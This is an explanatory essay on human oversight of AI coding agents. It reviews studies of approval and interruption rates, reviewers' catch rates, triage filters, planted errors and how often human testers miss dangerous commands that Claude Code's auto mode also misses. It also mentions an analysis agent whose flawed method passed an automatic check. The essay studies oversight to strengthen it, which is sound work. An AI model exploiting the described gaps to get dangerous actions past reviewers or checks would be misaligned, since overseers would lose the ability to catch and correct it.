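People who use agents every day seem to change how they intervene as they gain experience. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

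Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users have exchanged a gate for a switch. They may also have learned when an agent is likely to need help, and so focus their attention where it matters most.

A less favourable interpretation is that interruptions rise simply because people have turned off the approval prompts, so they can no longer reject an action without interrupting. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. The averages don't show that the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. The Decoder emphasises that experienced users intervene only slightly more often.

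The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. These reasons don't suggest that people were mostly preventing damage. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious harm, but we can't tell how many from these categories.

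I think the data are good evidence that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention, but weak evidence that they are better at preventing harm. Like an approval rate, an interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad actions there were to stop. More interruptions also don't necessarily mean better oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

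The agent can also stop itself, which helps when the overseer isn't watching. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. Such questions let the user direct the agent without first spotting a problem. But this only works if the agent asks when it should, and Yue's agent, if her diagnosis is right, had lost the only sentence telling it to ask.

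## The conditions under which human review catches errors

To prevent a harm, an overseer needs a way to prevent it, enough knowledge to recognise when to act, the presence of mind to act, and the wish to do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn this idea into a definition. They call an overseer effective only if she meets four conditions:

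- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and follow through, which includes staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

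Epistemic access covers the first three of the five links described earlier (the checkpoint shows the action, the reviewer understands it, and she recognises that it is wrong). Causal power covers the other two. A lack of self-control or fitting intentions helps explain why a reviewer with good information and a working "deny" button might still approve a bad action.

Sterz and colleagues attribute lapses of attention to the job rather than the person. If watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the job makes effective oversight impossible. A well-meaning overseer can also have conflicting intentions. Their example is a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check that the hiring software is fair. The online shop's developer has a similar conflict, because she wants the refund bug fixed by lunchtime but is also supposed to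 stop the agent if it fixes the bug badly.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, which can't establish how much each one matters in practice. Even a sensible measure can weaken oversight as well as improve it. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must justify their decisions to pay more attention, but someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) largely agrees with the four conditions and adds that people need jobs they find meaningful.

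### Six practical conditions

Companies need conditions more concrete than "epistemic access". Researchers have proposed many, but the evidence for them varies. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in its field. The evidence on agents is somewhat better but still uneven.

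| Condition | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| Few prompts | Observational, and one experiment found no benefit |
| Consequences stated plainly | Experimental, but the effect of the wording alone is uncertain |
| Evidence independent of the agent's account | Experimental for fact-checking, mostly argued for agents |
| Relevant skill | Observational |
| Enough time | Observational |
| Authority to refuse | Argued, with some supporting cases |

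Fewer prompts should leave people less tired, but fatigue is only one possible reason why Anthropic's testers got worse during their sessions. The filter in Yan's experiment cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and didn't help people block more overreach, though a larger cut, such as from 200 to 10, might have more effect.

The case for stating consequences plainly comes from the experiment with the raw invoices. People who saw a sentence describing what the action would do approved fewer malicious requests than people who saw the same facts in a log. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the sentence reduced these approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Giving people the facts at all made a bigger difference than stating them in a sentence.

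One sentence may also be too short to describe a complicated chain of events. When the violation depended on several linked steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 malicious requests.

The facts in both displays came from software that recorded the commands the agent ran and tracked which files it used to create other files. No group saw the same information in the agent's own words, so the experiment can't show how much it helped that the information came from an independent record.

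The best test of independent evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web for evidence, and different groups saw different parts of its work. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about.

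When the assistant's verdict was right, people who saw search results and word-for-word quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people working alone (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

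For an agent, the equivalent would be showing the reviewer the files a command will delete, without the agent's assurance that nobody needs them. The evidence in the experiment was only partly independent, because the assistant chose the quotations. In a later round, after people had become better at the task on their own, the evidence no longer helped them, and the assistant's full output, including its confidence, made them do worse.

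Reviewers' skill almost certainly matters, but researchers can't randomly assign years of experience. In the experiment with silent defects, programmers who rated their own Python skills higher found more defects. Practice at checking may matter too. The average accuracy of Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between rounds, though some of the less accurate raters may have dropped out.

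Programmers who found silent defects spent longer on the task, though partly because they also had to repair the code. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help them find rare targets in images. A reviewer therefore probably needs enough time to examine an action, but forcing her to wait won't necessarily make her examine it.

The reviewer's authority to refuse has the least direct support. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash. That finding concerns how responsible people feel and doesn't show whether they catch more errors. Two real cases are more informative. The student who spotted the malicious code from the AI Security Institute's test lacked this authority, while the Fedora maintainer had it and still gave in.

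Users should also be able to specify whether they are denying a single action or ruling out a whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. If the developer refuses to let the agent delete the old product photos, she shouldn't have to refuse again when it tries to delete them with a different command.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag to see whether the screener notices. A company could test the people who oversee its agents the same way, by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that won't run even if they approve it. Anthropic used this method to measure how often its testers caught dangerous commands.

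The best reason to plant errors is to measure how often reviewers catch them. If a company plants 40 dangerous commands over several months and its reviewers stop 10, their catch rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 40%. This estimate is imprecise, but the company can get it without waiting for 40 real incidents.

It is less clear that planted errors make people more vigilant, and they would have to be common to have much effect. In the image-search experiment described earlier, people still missed 16% of targets when a tenth of the images contained one. If an agent takes 300 actions and three are dangerous, the company would have to plant another 30 to reach a tenth. One prompt in eleven would then be fake, which developers might well resent.

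Feedback could help even if planted errors are rare. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who encounter a system's errors in training become better at identifying them later. The programmers looking for silent defects also improved after learning which of their solutions had worked, but the study had no comparison group without feedback.

The planted errors also need to vary. If every planted command looks alarming, reviewers could score well on the tests by reacting to alarming wording, as many players of the browser game seem to have done, and still miss dangerous commands that look routine.

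### Making people think first

A reviewer who reads an agent's plan before thinking about the task may check only whether the plan sounds sensible. Researchers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and reason before they accept an AI's suggestion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which these reduced but didn't eliminate over-reliance among 199 participants. The experiment didn't involve software review, where experienced reviewers might learn to get past a required question by typing a meaningless answer.

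A more recent trial, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plans. It gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI. Three of the tasks contained a deliberate error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group got no questions.

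People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, which fits the abstract's claim that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance." But neither group differed reliably from the people who got no questions, so the raw comparison doesn't show that adding questions to a plan is better than leaving it alone.

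The paper's adjusted analysis conflicts with its raw results. It associates questions about assumptions with less accurate feedback than no questions, but the group given those questions had the highest raw accuracy. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the raw results show the opposite. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in this analysis. If so, the corrected analysis would favour questions about assumptions over no questions, but that needs checking before anyone relies on it. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

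All these questions came after the AI had produced its plan. The mammogram experiments provide better evidence for forming a view beforehand, because people missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing the computer's marks. But this isn't a complete solution. In the study of privacy leaks, everyone wrote their own message before reading the agent's, yet fewer than a third noticed the leak and rejected the agent's message because of it.

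The developer could try a simple version by writing down which files and database tables she expects to change before she opens the agent's plan. If the plan includes a table that isn't on her list, she can ask why. Nobody has shown that this raises the catch rate for agents, but it takes only a minute.

### Adding a second person

Several people often judge better than one. In the first round of the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, while the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. Each sentence had an average of between five and six ratings.

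Whether combining reviewers' answers works for dangerous commands depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 15% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 3% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous commands stopped | Safe commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 15% | 3% |
| Any one of three can stop a command | 39% | 9% |
| At least two of three must object | 6% | 0.3% |

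A majority vote lowers the catch rate for dangerous commands because most reviewers miss most of them. It helps with fact-checking, where most people usually get the answer right. For rare and serious dangers, it makes more sense to let any single reviewer stop the action.

Even then, 39% is optimistic, because reviewers who read the same misleading prompt are likely to make the same mistake, and each may check less carefully if she expects someone else to catch errors. The EU AI Act's rule for biometric identification requires two people to confirm a match separately, which at least stops one from just agreeing with the other. Showing the second reviewer different evidence, such as the contents of a script instead of its name, would probably help more than showing her the same prompt.

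### Using AI to find faults

AI critiques can make people look at their work again. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes a large randomised study at ICLR 2025, an AI research conference, in which feedback from a model led reviewers to revise their reports and engage more with authors' replies. But a revised report doesn't necessarily contain fewer errors. The paper also describes a study in which AI reviewers found problems that people had missed, but were too critical of minor points. Someone who oversees an agent with the help of AI critiques still has to work out which objections matter.

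A detailed critique might also influence people too much. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study in which four people who read the same AI critique gave a paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have narrowed the range by drawing everyone's attention to the same problems, but four people are too few to tell whether it did, or whether their judgments improved.

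There is stronger evidence that AI help can make people worse at catching the AI's own mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from an AI with reasons for each, or worked through smaller questions, many of which the AI had already answered.

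| Accuracy of panels of three people | Alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, with possible answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items the AI got wrong, with possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items, with smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong, with smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Unassisted panels recognised 89.7% of a set of unsafe agent plans. They recognised 81.2% when given possible answers from the AI and 84.9% when given smaller questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people did better on the items the AI got right, so a company that measured only the average would miss the fall in the corrections it most needs.

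Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the results. Their assistants also proposed answers instead of criticising an agent's work. But the findings fit the results from fact-checking, where people over-relied on an AI's verdict and benefited from its evidence. An AI helper for the shop's developer should probably point out that a script deletes 4,000 rows and that no backup exists, without adding that the script looks safe.

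### Sending people the suspicious cases

If people can't review everything carefully, software can choose what they review. Suppose the shop's agent takes 300 actions in a day and three are dangerous. A developer who reviews every action catches 15% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 3% of the safe ones. Now suppose a filter flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 10% of the safe ones, and she reviews only the flagged actions. Of those, she catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones.

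| | Actions she reviews | Dangerous actions stopped, of 3 | Safe actions stopped, of 297 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 300 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Ask about flagged actions | 32 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Block every flagged action | 0 | 2.7 | 30 |

About 8% of the flagged actions are dangerous, compared with 1% of all actions. The developer also has more time for each flagged action. Reviewing all 300 actions for ten seconds each would take as long as reviewing the 32 flagged ones for about a minute and a half each.

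The rise in the developer's catch rate from 15% to 60% is an assumption, and Yan's result is a reason to doubt it. But that experiment raised the share of bad actions from 39% to 70%, so we can't infer from it what happens when the share rises from 1% to 8%. Triage can also be worthwhile with a much smaller improvement. If the developer still caught only 15% of the dangerous actions she saw, she would stop 0.41 dangerous actions on average instead of 0.45, with about a ninth of the prompts. If her catch rate rose above 17%, she would stop more than before.

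Blocking every flagged action stops the largest number of dangerous actions, but it also stops about 27 more safe actions than asking the reviewer does. In this example, blocking is the better choice if a dangerous action does more than about 25 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. The difference could be smaller in practice, because a blocked agent can often find another way to do the job. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a blocked agent can try a safer route or ask the user, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

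*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a triage prototype built by an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. It approved about 90% of an agent's actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. The article, which Anthropic published, doesn't report how many dangerous actions the filter or the people caught.

A filter could also send people the cases it classifies with low confidence. Jain and colleagues did this with the 280 sentences their AI classified with the least confidence. People's majority verdicts were right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using people for these sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and giving people the evidence raised it to 91.3%.

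Using an AI's confidence to decide when to rely on a person doesn't always work, because the AI may be confident about the cases in which it needs help. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, models, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for choosing between the person and the AI in each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever did better alone.

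Hossain and colleagues suggest asking people about cases that the software lacks the evidence to decide. Their monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also returned "unknown" for two of 120 harmless actions. Most of the "unknown" cases were violations, but only because half of all the test cases were. If 1% of actions were violations, the same rates would make only about 3% of the "unknown" cases violations, and the reviewer would again be looking for something rare.

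### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

Human review is most useful when it catches what the software misses. In Anthropic's trial, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. If the testers' results were independent of one another, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked less alarming.

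If either the tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 of 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Even if their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have stopped only about 90.5%, so the testers added little more because they caught few commands than because they missed the same ones as auto mode. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, testers like these would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that auto mode had missed.

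The trial didn't test knowledge specific to a user or project, so an expert might add more than these figures suggest. A model can recognise a clearly dangerous command without that knowledge, but an expert reviewing a change to a live payment system might know that a particular server must stay on until midnight.

People added more in the study by Shi and colleagues. On 12.7% of all items, unassisted panels were right and the AI they were compared with was wrong. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical mistakes, the overlap between people's mistakes and an AI's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. A person can therefore be a more useful addition than a second model, even if the person is no more accurate. But the researchers chose tasks on which both people and models made many mistakes, so 12.7% is not an estimate of how often people could correct an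 agent in ordinary work.

Some engineers already reserve their attention for cases where they expect to have knowledge the software lacks. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action when the agent changes live infrastructure. This policy is reasonable, but nobody has measured which errors his checks catch.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

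An overseer's knowledge is useful only if the agent and her employer let her apply it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that companies often expect users to prevent failures without giving them the means. They say effective oversight needs knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. These requirements are close to Sterz and colleagues' epistemic access and causal power. The report puts less emphasis on attention and motivation, although it asks employers to provide time and training.

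Passi and Singh compare three ways of overseeing an agent, partly through fieldwork in a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents on scientific tasks.

| | When it happens | What it can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | After the work | Reveal a bad method behind a plausible result | The records are long, and harm may already have happened |
| Monitoring | During the work | Stop a small mistake before it grows | The person has to interpret changing information quickly |
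| Steering | Before the work | Rule out known mistakes | The person has to anticipate them |

An agent analyzing fruit fly data was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average the results across all the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed an automatic check, and the researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked. Someone without their knowledge of the method might have accepted the same steps.

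Auditing everything this way would take too long. In another study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Monitoring therefore has to focus on a few useful signs. One researcher plots the movement of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has gone wrong in the analysis. The check takes a few seconds, but it wouldn't catch every error. If an agent labelled every movement one video frame too late, the plot could still look normal. The example is also only indirect evidence about live monitoring, because the laboratory examines agents' work only after each run.

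The fewer instructions scientists give an agent, the more room it has to choose a bad method, but if they specify every step, they do much of the work themselves. In one small test, an agent did slightly worse with few instructions than with detailed ones, but cost less to run.

Passi and Singh recommend that agent developers explain how to use the controls, show information that suits the user and the task, and let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They want companies that deploy agents to secure access to logs, decide who can halt an agent or demand a rerun, and give those people time and training. They also want these companies to organise oversight at several levels instead of leaving it to each user.

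Some of this advice has better evidence than the rest. Relevant information helped people stop bad actions in the invoice experiment, but letting Magentic-UI users click through to evidence didn't help them catch more errors. Steering is most reliable when software enforces a firm limit, but most of the rules in Yan's experiment didn't set one. The case for giving overseers time, training and authority still rests mostly on argument, as does the proposal in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to rotate overseers before they lose concentration.

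Passi and Singh make six recommendations, but they don't recommend that companies measure how many errors their overseers catch. A company that gives someone the time and authority to halt an agent could plant a few errors and check whether she halts it.
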